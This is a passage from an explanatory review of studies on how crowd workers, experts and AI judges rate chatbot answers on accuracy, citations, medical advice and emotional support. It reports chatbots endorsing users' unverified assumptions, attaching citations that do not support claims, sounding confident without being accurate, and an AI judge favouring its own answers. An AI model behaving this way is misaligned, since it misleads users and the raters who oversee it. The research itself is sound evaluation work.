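GPT-4 wrote each version at two lengths, about 100 and 50 words, and the researchers checked and edited the results by hand. The versions are separate texts rather than one text with a few words changed, so they may differ in other ways too.

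On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers in the United States made 5,280 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two answers shown side by side or declaring a tie. Twenty "experts" judged 200 of the same pairs. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and had attended two tutorials, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. They followed the same instructions as the crowd, spent about two minutes on each pair and listed no errors, so their verdicts are overall ratings by educated people rather than an expert error audit.

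Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo scores, a system from chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1,000 points and gains points by winning comparisons, more of them if the opponent has a high score. The scores predict how often answer A will beat answer B, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here R is the Elo score. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

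| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

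The crowd did notice false facts. Among the longer answers, its scores fall as the errors get worse, but only slightly. The crowd rated correct answers 66 points above those with several major errors, which means it would prefer the correct answer in only 59% of comparisons. The experts rated them 270 points higher, which means they would prefer the correct answer in 83%.

Length affected the crowd's ratings more than accuracy did. Averaged over the table, halving an answer's length lowered its rating by 93 points, while several major errors lowered it by about 50. The crowd would prefer a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time. Preferring a longer answer for its detail is reasonable only if the detail is true. The experts also rated short answers lower, by 154 points, but major errors lowered their ratings by about 230, and they would choose the short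 correct answer over the long false one 69% of the time.

Wu and Aji also conclude that judges prefer factual errors to grammatical ones, but this result is weaker. Among the crowd, answers with major factual errors led those with bad grammar by 10 points, which amounts to winning 51% of the time, and the crowd seems to have hardly minded either flaw. The experts clearly preferred the bad grammar.

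On the 200 pairs that both groups judged, the crowd and the experts agreed little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08). But their Elo rankings of the twelve kinds of answer put 55 of the 66 possible pairs in the same order (a tau of 0.67), because averaging over many comparisons revealed an order that was hard to see in individual verdicts. The most serious exception is the long answer with several major errors, which the crowd ranked fifth and the experts ninth. It accounts for four of the eleven pairs that the two groups ordered differently. A developer who relied on the crowd would therefore get most of the ranking right but overrate a system that gives detailed, fluent and false answers.

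The experts also failed in places. They scored short correct answers about the same as long ones with several minor errors, and well below long ones with a single minor error. When Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, the experts gave short correct answers a language score of 1,068 and those with bad grammar 884. Short answers with major factual errors got 879 for language even though there was nothing wrong with their language, so the false facts had evidently lowered the score. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so gaps of about 50 points may be due to chance, but the gap between the correct answers and those with factual errors is nearly 190.

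Asking the crowd about accuracy directly didn't help. The gap between correct answers and those with several major errors was 66 points on the overall verdict but only 26 on accuracy. This suggests that the workers mostly didn't know which statements were false, rather than that they gave accuracy too little weight in the overall verdict. Nothing in the task made them check.

GPT-4 has had several successors since 2023, but a test with planted errors goes out of date slowly because it measures the raters. The test may match real use less closely now, since few current chatbots would recommend ten cups of coffee a day. But crowd workers who miss that error are unlikely to do better with subtler ones.

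### The errors behind an overall score

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) studied which errors people take into account when they give a text a single overall score. It used errors that language models had made by themselves, not planted ones. The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four models, including Falcon 40B and Cohere's Command. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it contained a factual error, repeated itself or refused a reasonable request.

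The researchers then fitted a regression model to estimate how much each type of error lowers the overall score. Six of the ten types had an effect. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and "inconsistency" (misrepresenting information the user had supplied) lowered it by much less.

The other four error types had no measurable effect, but each occurred in under 1% of the texts, which is too few to conclude that people don't care about them. Bad grammar was one of the four, so even in 2023 models wrote well enough that lay raters had little chance to tell them apart by their language.

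The small weight of factual errors may mean that raters care less about facts than about getting an answer at all, or that they didn't notice the errors. The people who marked errors agreed less about factual errors than about any other type (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals), and a regression underestimates the effect of anything measured so unreliably. A different group scored the texts, so a scorer may also have given a text a high score because she missed an error that the other group had marked.

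Even when lay raters mark errors one by one, their overall impression of a text can influence what they mark. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that the model had written in response to a different request. Over 97% of the time, raters correctly scored it below the text beside it. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a text less true. The experts in Wu and Aji's study made a similar mistake when they gave false answers low marks for language.

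### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues suspected that raters also judge truth by tone. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowd workers rated 1,500 of the resulting texts and marked errors in them. Because tone might also affect how many errors a model makes, the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used the results as the expert standard.

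Crowd workers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. In one comparison they got the direction wrong, reporting more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be false.

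Raters also gave higher overall scores to texts they found more assertive (correlation 0.68). Some of this may be deserved, since a text that hedges everything is less useful. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence of bias, although the researchers knew what they were looking for and call their checks "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings".

This kind of bias can change how systems rank. If one model is more confident than another without being more accurate, its errors will be harder for lay raters to see, and hiring more raters won't help. The bias also matters for developers who train models on people's preferences. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* notes that a pleasing response "is not necessarily a *useful* one", and training on biased preferences can reward confidence.

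### Ratings and expectations

The raters in these experiments did not know which model had written an answer, whereas most users know and already have an opinion of the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with more recent systems, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.

Each of 162 crowd workers first saw a page describing a model, with its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The description was true for a third of them. Another third used a weaker model than the page described, for example GPT-3.5 labeled as GPT-5, and the rest used a stronger one. All then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. They rated the model's usefulness, ease of use and intelligence before and after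 the tasks.

The description affected people's ratings of the model before they used it. People who expected a better model than they were about to get rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the real model and not on the description.

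Morabito and colleagues then found that the strongest predictors of changes in people's ratings were whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it. An increase of one standard deviation in either went with a change of 0.36 to 0.50 standard deviations in the ratings. The quality of the finished work was not a statistically significant predictor, with corresponding figures of −0.01 for ratings of usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for ratings of intelligence.

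The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Someone who expected a good model and got one has no reason to change her rating, so a change in rating is a poor test of whether ratings reflect quality. The measure of quality was also noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters' scores correlated with one another, which could hide a modest effect. But the measure did distinguish strong models from weak ones.

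The result is a good reason to hide system names from raters, as the experiments with planted errors did. It is less relevant to blind comparisons, and hiding names does not reduce raters' preference for long or confident answers.

### A crowd study of answers with sources

Many chatbots now search for documents and use them to write an answer with citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of whether crowd workers can judge such answers, and reached a much more favourable conclusion than Wu and Aji did.

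The study used 65 search topics with six answers each, three written by people and three by GPT-4o. All the writers had the same 20 passages to work from and aimed for about 250 words. The 420 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs on seven criteria, with five workers judging every pair. Including some pairs repeated in reverse order, there were 1,352 pairs and 47,320 judgments.

Each judgment cost about 6 cents, so a verdict from five workers cost about 30 cents. The whole collection cost $3,673, including fees and pilot tests, and workers earned about $13 an hour.

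| Criterion (which answer ...) | Agreement, all workers | Agreement, without the weakest workers | Average grade, people's answers | Average grade, GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers the query better | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| is easier to follow | 0.18 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| has a more consistent style | 0.11 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| looks at more aspects | 0.28 | 0.44 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
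| explains things in more detail | 0.28 | 0.45 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| is clearer about how views fit together | 0.14 | 0.42 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| is better overall | 0.17 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely workers agreed on grades from 1 to 6. Before any filtering, they agreed most on how much of the topic an answer covered and least on style. Their agreement on overall quality was below the average for the seven criteria, so overall ratings were not the most reliable.

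Gienapp and colleagues estimated each worker's competence and left out roughly the weakest quarter, which raised mean agreement from 0.19 to 0.41. Leaving out the 21% of pairs on which workers mostly failed to reach a majority raised it to 0.48. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the method infers competence from how well a worker agrees with the others. Removing the workers it rates lowest is therefore bound to increase agreement, whether or not the majority is right.

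Even so, workers' combined ratings are more reliable than the low agreement between individuals suggests. By the usual formula for pooled ratings (Spearman–Brown), the average rating from five workers with an agreement of 0.19 has a reliability of about 0.54, and the average from four of the better workers has a reliability of about 0.74. That is good enough for many comparisons of systems, and the price is low.

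Other results also speak for the crowd:

- Workers agreed equally well in the first and second half of a questionnaire, and when the two answers swapped places, so neither tiredness nor the order of presentation seems to have done much harm.
- They could tell the criteria apart. Their verdicts on coverage had a tau of only about 0.2 with their verdicts on which answer was easier to follow. GPT-4o, which judged some of the same pairs, gave much the same verdict on everything.
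- Comparing two answers worked better than scoring one at a time. In a smaller test with scores on four-point scales, agreement was only 0.21 even after the same correction for competence.

The contrast with Hosking's raters, who let a general impression influence their error marks, may be due to the questions asked. It's easier to see which of two texts covers more aspects of a topic than whether either contains a false statement.

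Gienapp and colleagues left out that second question. They dropped two criteria, factual correctness and consistency with the sources, because judging them would have required closely comparing each answer with its documents. For "topical correctness", workers judged only which answer dealt better with the query. They spent an average of 100 seconds on each pair, barely enough time to read 500 words and answer seven questions, let alone open the sources.

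The study therefore gives good evidence that the crowd's verdicts are reliable, but little that they are valid. In its only expert check, three of the researchers acted as experts and judged 30 pairs that the crowd had found hard to decide. They hardly agreed with one another either (mean alpha 0.03), which shows that these pairs really were hard, perhaps because the answers were equally good. The check didn't cover the other pairs, so it's unknown whether experts would have confirmed the crowd's verdicts on those.

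The crowd preferred GPT-4o's answers to those written by people, but nobody checked which were more accurate. The workers may have been right about everything they were asked and still have chosen the less accurate answer. They found GPT-4o's texts easier to follow, although a standard readability formula put them at university level and the human ones at high-school level. They also strongly preferred bulleted lists, which GPT-4o's rivals can produce just as easily. An organiser can rely on such a crowd to learn which layout readers like, but needs to set a different task to learn which system misstates its sources.

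### Citations that don't support their claims

A citation can make an answer look trustworthy even when the cited page doesn't support it, so someone has to open the page and check. Liu, Zhang and Liang had people do this for four generative search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). On average, only 51.5% of the generated sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

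People also rated how useful the answers seemed, and the engines whose answers seemed more useful tended to have worse citations. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but perceived usefulness would need to show the opposite pattern to be a cheap substitute for checking citations.

*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar gap in around 12,000 votes by users comparing chatbots that could search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. This is an understandable shortcut, since counting citations is faster than reading them, but a system can exploit it by citing more. In Gienapp and colleagues' study, GPT-4o cited an average of 9.2 documents per answer, compared with 6.3 for the human writers. The extra citations may have helped GPT-4o with the crowd, though the researchers didn't test this.

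The 2023 percentages describe products that their makers have since replaced or changed, so they don't show how often current systems cite badly. The readers' shortcut is likely to last longer, since it appeared again in 2025 with newer models, and if bad citations become rarer, readers will have even less reason to look for them.

### Experts who don't check the sources

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists and engineers check a chatbot's answers about their own papers, which gave these experts about the best possible chance of catching such errors. The participants, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, each chose three papers and asked the chatbot twelve questions about them. They read its answers and commented aloud on whatever they thought was wrong. In the second half of the session,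 they went through the answers again with a checklist of 34 questions, based on errors that an earlier group of experts had identified.

| Error | Experts who noticed it unprompted | Experts who noticed it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
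| Invented or wrong citation details | 1 | 8 |

The right-hand column seems to count mainly errors that an expert had not already raised, which would explain the zero. For citations, the paper's text names only five experts instead of eight, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Without a checklist, the experts were good at finding the kinds of errors their training had prepared them to find. One expert had asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation". The chatbot's answer treated a crash as nominal operation, and the expert objected that the two are mutually exclusive. A lay rater would most likely have missed this. But only one of the ten experts set out to check whether the citations were correct. Others came across wrong citations by accident, including one who noticed an error in their own name.

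Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts did not know that language models often invent citations, and that checking references is tedious when time is short. Both explanations are plausible. A specialist knows which claims in her field are doubtful, but an invented reference to a familiar journal looks right until she tries to find it.

The checklist may not explain all of the improvement. The experts were also looking at the answers for a second time, and translators in Riley and colleagues' experiment found many more errors just by rereading their own work. But a second look can't easily explain why the experts found so many more citation errors and so few additional misinterpretations. It seems more likely that they found the citation errors because the checklist prompted them to check the citations.

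The chatbot ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model that was already old when the paper appeared. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose it because it could run on local computers and let them trace the source of an error, and they acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to more powerful systems. A better model will presumably invent fewer references, but this doesn't change whether an expert looks for errors.

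The "expert ratings" reported in an evaluation amount to an error audit only if the experts followed a procedure for checking. Wu and Aji's experts had degrees and tutorials but no procedure for checking facts, and they overlooked errors that a quick search would have exposed. The scientists knew the papers better than anyone and still missed false references until a list of questions prompted them to look again. An employer that wants to know whether citations are sound has to make checking them part of the task and allow time for it.

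The experts also found the 34 questions tiring, even for a dozen answers each. Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose that programs do the mechanical checks, such as whether a cited article exists or has the page cited. Experts would then have more time for the errors that only they can recognise, such as when an answer describes a method correctly but leaves out why it failed.

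## Health advice and emotional support: lay raters against clinicians

The scientists who checked a chatbot's answers about their own papers could compare the answers with the papers. People who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a quarrel usually have nothing similar to check. They would need medical knowledge to notice that an answer leaves out an important warning, and they have no document to show them that the chatbot agreed too readily with their account of a quarrel. Clinical training is supposed to help people notice both problems, so one would expect clinicians and lay raters to disagree more here than elsewhere.

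### Comfort and agreement

Suppose a woman writes that a friend has cancelled dinner for the second time and obviously no longer cares about her. A reply can soothe her by saying her disappointment makes sense, or suggest that the friend may be overworked, which psychologists call reframing. It can also agree that the friend no longer cares, although nobody in the conversation knows this. Agreeing may sound just as kind, but it could leave her more upset than before.

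Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay people notice the difference. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times: without further instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. The researchers then coded the replies for nine kinds of behaviour, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups:

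- *Soothing* means acknowledging feelings, calming the person down and affirming her worth.
- *Reframing* means offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology or contradicting her view of who is to blame.
- *Endorsing* means sharing her moral judgment, stating her assumptions as fact or raising the emotional temperature.

For each behaviour, a rater decides whether it occurs and, if so, rates its strength from 1 to 4. This resembles an error audit, except that the rater records what a reply does, not whether it was the right thing to say.

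Two AI models applied the rubric to nearly all the replies. GPT-5.6 was more soothing in both the friend and therapist roles than it was without instructions. In the friend role, it also endorsed more, by 0.21 standard deviations, and reframed slightly less. In the therapist role, it endorsed less, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reframed more.

Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies. Ninety-four lay raters, all American adults recruited online, rated the same 60 replies and 30 others. Each lay rater read one post and its three replies, so each reply received about three ratings. The lay raters did not know that an AI model had written the replies. They used a version of the rubric adapted for lay people, and also rated how helpful and how desirable each reply was from 0 to 4.

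### What the lay raters missed

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay sensitivity | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay specificity | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement between single lay raters | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The first two rows compare the lay majority with cases on which both experts agreed. In the other rows, 1 is perfect agreement.

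The lay majority caught 18 (60%) of the 30 cases of endorsing that both experts had marked. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. If 300 of 1,000 replies stated the user's assumptions as fact, lay raters would catch 180 of them at the 60% rate and miss 120. They would also wrongly flag 98 of the other 700, because they correctly pass only 86% of such replies. A company that wanted to find and correct replies that state users' assumptions as fact would need a more accurate method.

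The table gives only limited support to Chi and colleagues' conclusion that lay people have particular difficulty identifying endorsement. Lay raters could tell whether soothing, reframing or endorsing was present about equally well. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 145% for soothing, 147% for reframing and 146% for endorsing, where guessing would give 100%. Raters said yes readily to soothing, which occurs in most replies, and less readily to endorsing, which is rarer. Flagging a reply when even one of its three raters marks endorsement would catch more cases but also produce more false alarms.

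Agreement between lay raters was very poor, at 0.08, but agreement between experts was only 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.64. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.41, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This comparison favors the lay raters, because averaging removes noise from both sets of ratings, while the 0.40 comes from individual experts' ratings.

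One can allow for that by asking how well the two averages would agree if both groups were measuring the same thing and differed only through noise. The Spearman–Brown formula for pooled ratings gives a reliability of 0.207 for the average of three lay raters and 0.571 for the average of two experts. The expected agreement is then

$$\sqrt{0.207 \times 0.571} \approx 0.34$$

The actual figure of 0.41 is no lower, so noise alone could explain why lay people and experts agreed so poorly on endorsing. For soothing and reframing, the same calculation gives 0.70 and 0.66, well above the actual 0.53 and 0.51, so any real difference in what the two groups saw is more likely there. The reliabilities are too uncertain for these results to be exact, but they suggest that the lay raters could recognize endorsement but rated it inconsistently. Adding raters would reduce the noise, but it would take about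 27 per reply to bring the reliability of the average to 0.7.

Part of the experts' disagreement may come from the rubric. Its lowest level for stating assumptions as fact is labelled "No endorsement", but raters reach that level only after answering that endorsement is present. When a reply only repeats the user's view as hers, it's unclear whether to answer "no" or "yes, at level 1". The instructions for the AI judges include an example that uses "yes, at level 1".

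### Why equal helpfulness proves little

Lay raters gave the friend's replies an average of 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78. This met the criterion for equivalence that Chi and colleagues had set in advance, a difference of less than 0.50 points. But half a point is a wide margin when the averages for all three roles lie within 0.14 points of one another. The confidence interval for the difference, from −0.08 to 0.27, rules out a large preference for either role but allows for a modest preference for the friend. For desirability, where the friend scored 2.93 and the therapist 2.67, the replies passed the same test but failed one with a limit of 0.40.

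The model stated the user's assumptions as fact only 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist, so many pairs of replies can't have differed much in this respect, and even a perfectly observant rater might have scored the two roles alike. Comparing replies to the same post that do and don't endorse the user's assumptions, regardless of role, would test the raters' preferences more directly.

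Endorsement can also be correct. If an employer has withheld someone's wages and she calls this unfair, a reply that endorses her moral judgment is right. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that designers should worry about replies that treat an uncertain interpretation as settled. But the part of their rubric that covers moral judgments doesn't record whether the judgment was justified. They also didn't measure whether endorsement left anyone worse off, and their raters were reading about other people's troubles. The study therefore can't show that a rater who found an endorsing reply helpful was wrong.

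The experts coded behaviours but did not rate helpfulness, so we don't know whether clinicians would have preferred the therapist's replies or, like the lay raters, found both roles about equally helpful. The results do show that a helpfulness score is a poor measure of endorsement, so a company that wants to know how often its chatbot takes sides has to ask raters about that directly.

### Inaccurate medical answers

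Physicians can say with more confidence that a medical answer is wrong. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used physicians' judgments to test lay people. *NEJM AI* published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, answered 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to the public. Four physicians rated whether each answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Their combined verdicts put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. In the main experiment, 96 online participants read ten questions with one answer each, without knowing who had written the answers. The pool contained 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy answers by GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy answers by GPT-3.

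| Participants' ratings | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (yes or no) | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants were very bad at detecting errors. They rejected only 13% of the less accurate answers, compared with 5% of the accurate ones, and said they were about equally likely to follow either kind of advice. The less accurate answers scored slightly lower in every row, though, so a large number of lay ratings might still rank an accurate system above an inaccurate one.

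The physicians' labels determine how bad this result is, and there are two reasons to doubt them. First, three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough for a "low accuracy" label, so the label did not always mean that an answer was wrong. Second, the physicians seem to have known they were judging an AI model. In a further test, Shekar and colleagues compared three of the original four physicians, who knew the source of each answer, with six others who did not. The three rated GPT-3's answers significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers, while the six others' ratings showed no significant difference. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have deserved a better label, and participants may have been right to accept them. But an acceptance rate of 87% would look reasonable only if most of these labels were wrong.

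Participants may have given the doctors low scores because of poor presentation, which makes the scores less alarming. The doctors' answers were forum posts, some hasty and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with models more recent than GPT-3. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT best for accuracy, completeness and urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three models favourably and hardly distinguished between them.

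The lay people and the physicians answered different questions, so we can't conclude that the lay people overlooked what the physicians saw. The lay people judged how easy an answer was to understand, how trustworthy it seemed and whether they could act on it. An incomplete answer can be easy to understand, and lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to follow when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. Trustworthiness is the closest of these measures to accuracy, and for Gemini, lay trust ratings rose with physicians' accuracy ratings.

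The researchers also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Physicians may find a short answer incomplete, while lay readers may appreciate it. Raters also had few made-up facts to catch, since physicians flagged them in fewer than 1% of their ratings for any model. The study had ten lay raters, averaging about 25 years of age, and is too small to settle how well patients judge current chatbots.

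### Missing warnings

As models invent fewer facts, more of the remaining risk may lie in what they leave out. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a study in which fifteen physicians assessed four chatbots, gives examples of dangerous omissions. When someone dependent on alcohol asks how to stop drinking, the chatbot doesn't mention that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. When a parent asks how to manage a child's fever, it doesn't mention that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so a lay rater who doesn't know the missing warning has no reason to lower the score.

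*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the completeness of medical chatbots' answers less than their factual accuracy, safety or empathy. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which evaluated the AI summaries above Google's search results, suggests that this gap matters. When the summaries were scored against criteria from physicians, omissions accounted for most of the accuracy points they lost, and false statements for only 11%.

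The same evaluation suggests that a general question about correctness isn't enough. Of the summaries, 93.4% passed a general check for incorrect information. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had also named a specific false or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, such as advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The summary made such a claim in 22.2% of these cases. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so they aren't directly comparable, but some summaries passed the general check and still made the claim that physicians had warned against.

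Asking lay raters a more specific question could help, as the checklist did for the NASA scientists. A lay rater can't be expected to know how quickly a drug becomes toxic, but she may well be able to check whether an answer recommends testing every two weeks. The physician's knowledge would be built into the question, so the lay rater would only have to read carefully.

### AI models as judges

An AI model can also do the rating, usually for less money than a crowd. In Chi's study of emotional support, the two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the experts' average more closely than lay raters did on endorsing, soothing and reframing. On endorsing, their agreement was 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the average of about three lay raters. On soothing and reframing, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.72.

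Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed the experts, because it is easier to agree with the average of two experts than with one expert, whose ratings are noisier. They had also used Qwen's scores to select replies with high and low endorsement, and such clear contrasts make agreement easier than it would be on an ordinary mixture of replies. Claude's scores played no part in the selection, so its similar result at least shows that the agreement didn't depend on using the same model to select and score the replies.

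AI judges did much worse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which compared them with medical specialists. The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool. Answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Working within their own specialties, 149 practising physicians compared the answers in pairs on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

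The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five criteria. On accuracy, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. The difference was −1.5 points for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. The researchers then had the three general models judge the same pairs.

| AI judge | Average tau with the physicians' ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
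| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |
| All three combined | −0.067 |

Feng and colleagues report that the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best tool but not on the other ranks. That seems to overstate the agreement on the best tool a little. The values look like taus averaged over the five criteria, each comparing four tools and so only six pairs. A judge that puts the right tool first on a criterion orders three of those pairs correctly, so its tau can't fall below 0 even if it reverses the other three tools. GPT-5.5's negative average therefore implies that it got the winner wrong on at least one criterion, and so did the combined judges. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But the physicians rated Claude and Gemini so similarly for accuracy that a judge that swapped them made no serious mistake.

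The physicians' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. The physicians gave preferences on five criteria, took a median of about two minutes per comparison, and did not list errors. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 on verifiability. They also tended to prefer longer answers, as crowd workers did in Wu and Aji's experiment. On accuracy, every tool won more often than it lost when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may partly explain its poor results.

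OpenEvidence, which had an interest in the result, supplied the questions and emailed the survey to physicians. About half of the participants had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence still led among those without one, but by a smaller margin.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that AI models judge empathy well and medicine badly. For emotional support, the AI judges had a detailed rubric with examples, could find everything they needed in the text and did not rate their own replies. For the clinical answers, they had to decide which was better without a rubric, needed medical knowledge from outside the text and had their own answers among the candidates. Chi's figures are also for individual replies, whereas Feng's are for the order of four systems.

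An older study suggests the instructions matter a lot. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 requests in their own field. GPT-4 and ten lay people per field judged the same pairs.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
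|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 in the role of an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 in the role of an expert | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 seems to have judged more like the lay people than like the experts. The written explanations also suggest this. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems of this kind. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the experts often preferred a short answer that wouldn't overwhelm a client. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 judged like lay people because developers train such models on lay people's preferences.

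The numerical evidence for this similarity is weaker than the paper suggests. The percentages for agreement with GPT-4 are all multiples of 4, as they would be if each were a count out of 25 pairs. If so, the lay people agreed with GPT-4 on 20 pairs and the dietitians on 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, which would fit a calculation that treated each group's 250 individual ratings as independent, even though they all concerned the same 25 pairs. The figures also don't show how often the lay people agreed with the dietitians. The two groups could have agreed on anywhere from 11 to 21 of the 25 pairs.

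In Chi's study, the AI judges agreed more with the experts than with the lay raters. Their agreement with the lay average on endorsing was only 0.34 to 0.40. Chi's judges were newer models than GPT-4, but they also had different instructions. GPT-4 had to choose the answer it preferred overall, while Chi's judges looked for behaviours that a clinical psychologist had helped to define. An AI judge that only gives a preference may therefore share some of a crowd's biases, and an organiser can't tell to what extent without at least a small set of expert ratings for comparison.

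## What happens when systems are selected or trained on lay ratings

Comparing lay ratings with expert judgments shows how well the ratings work at that time. The agreement can weaken once developers use the ratings to choose or train their systems, because this favors whatever earns high ratings, including features unrelated to correctness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

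Suppose a lay rating is the sum of an answer's correctness and its appeal (its length, layout and tone), and that the two vary independently from system to system. If someone picks systems for their high ratings, the average share of the gain in rating that is also a gain in correctness is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{Var(correctness)}}{\text{Var(correctness)} + \text{Var(appeal)}}$$

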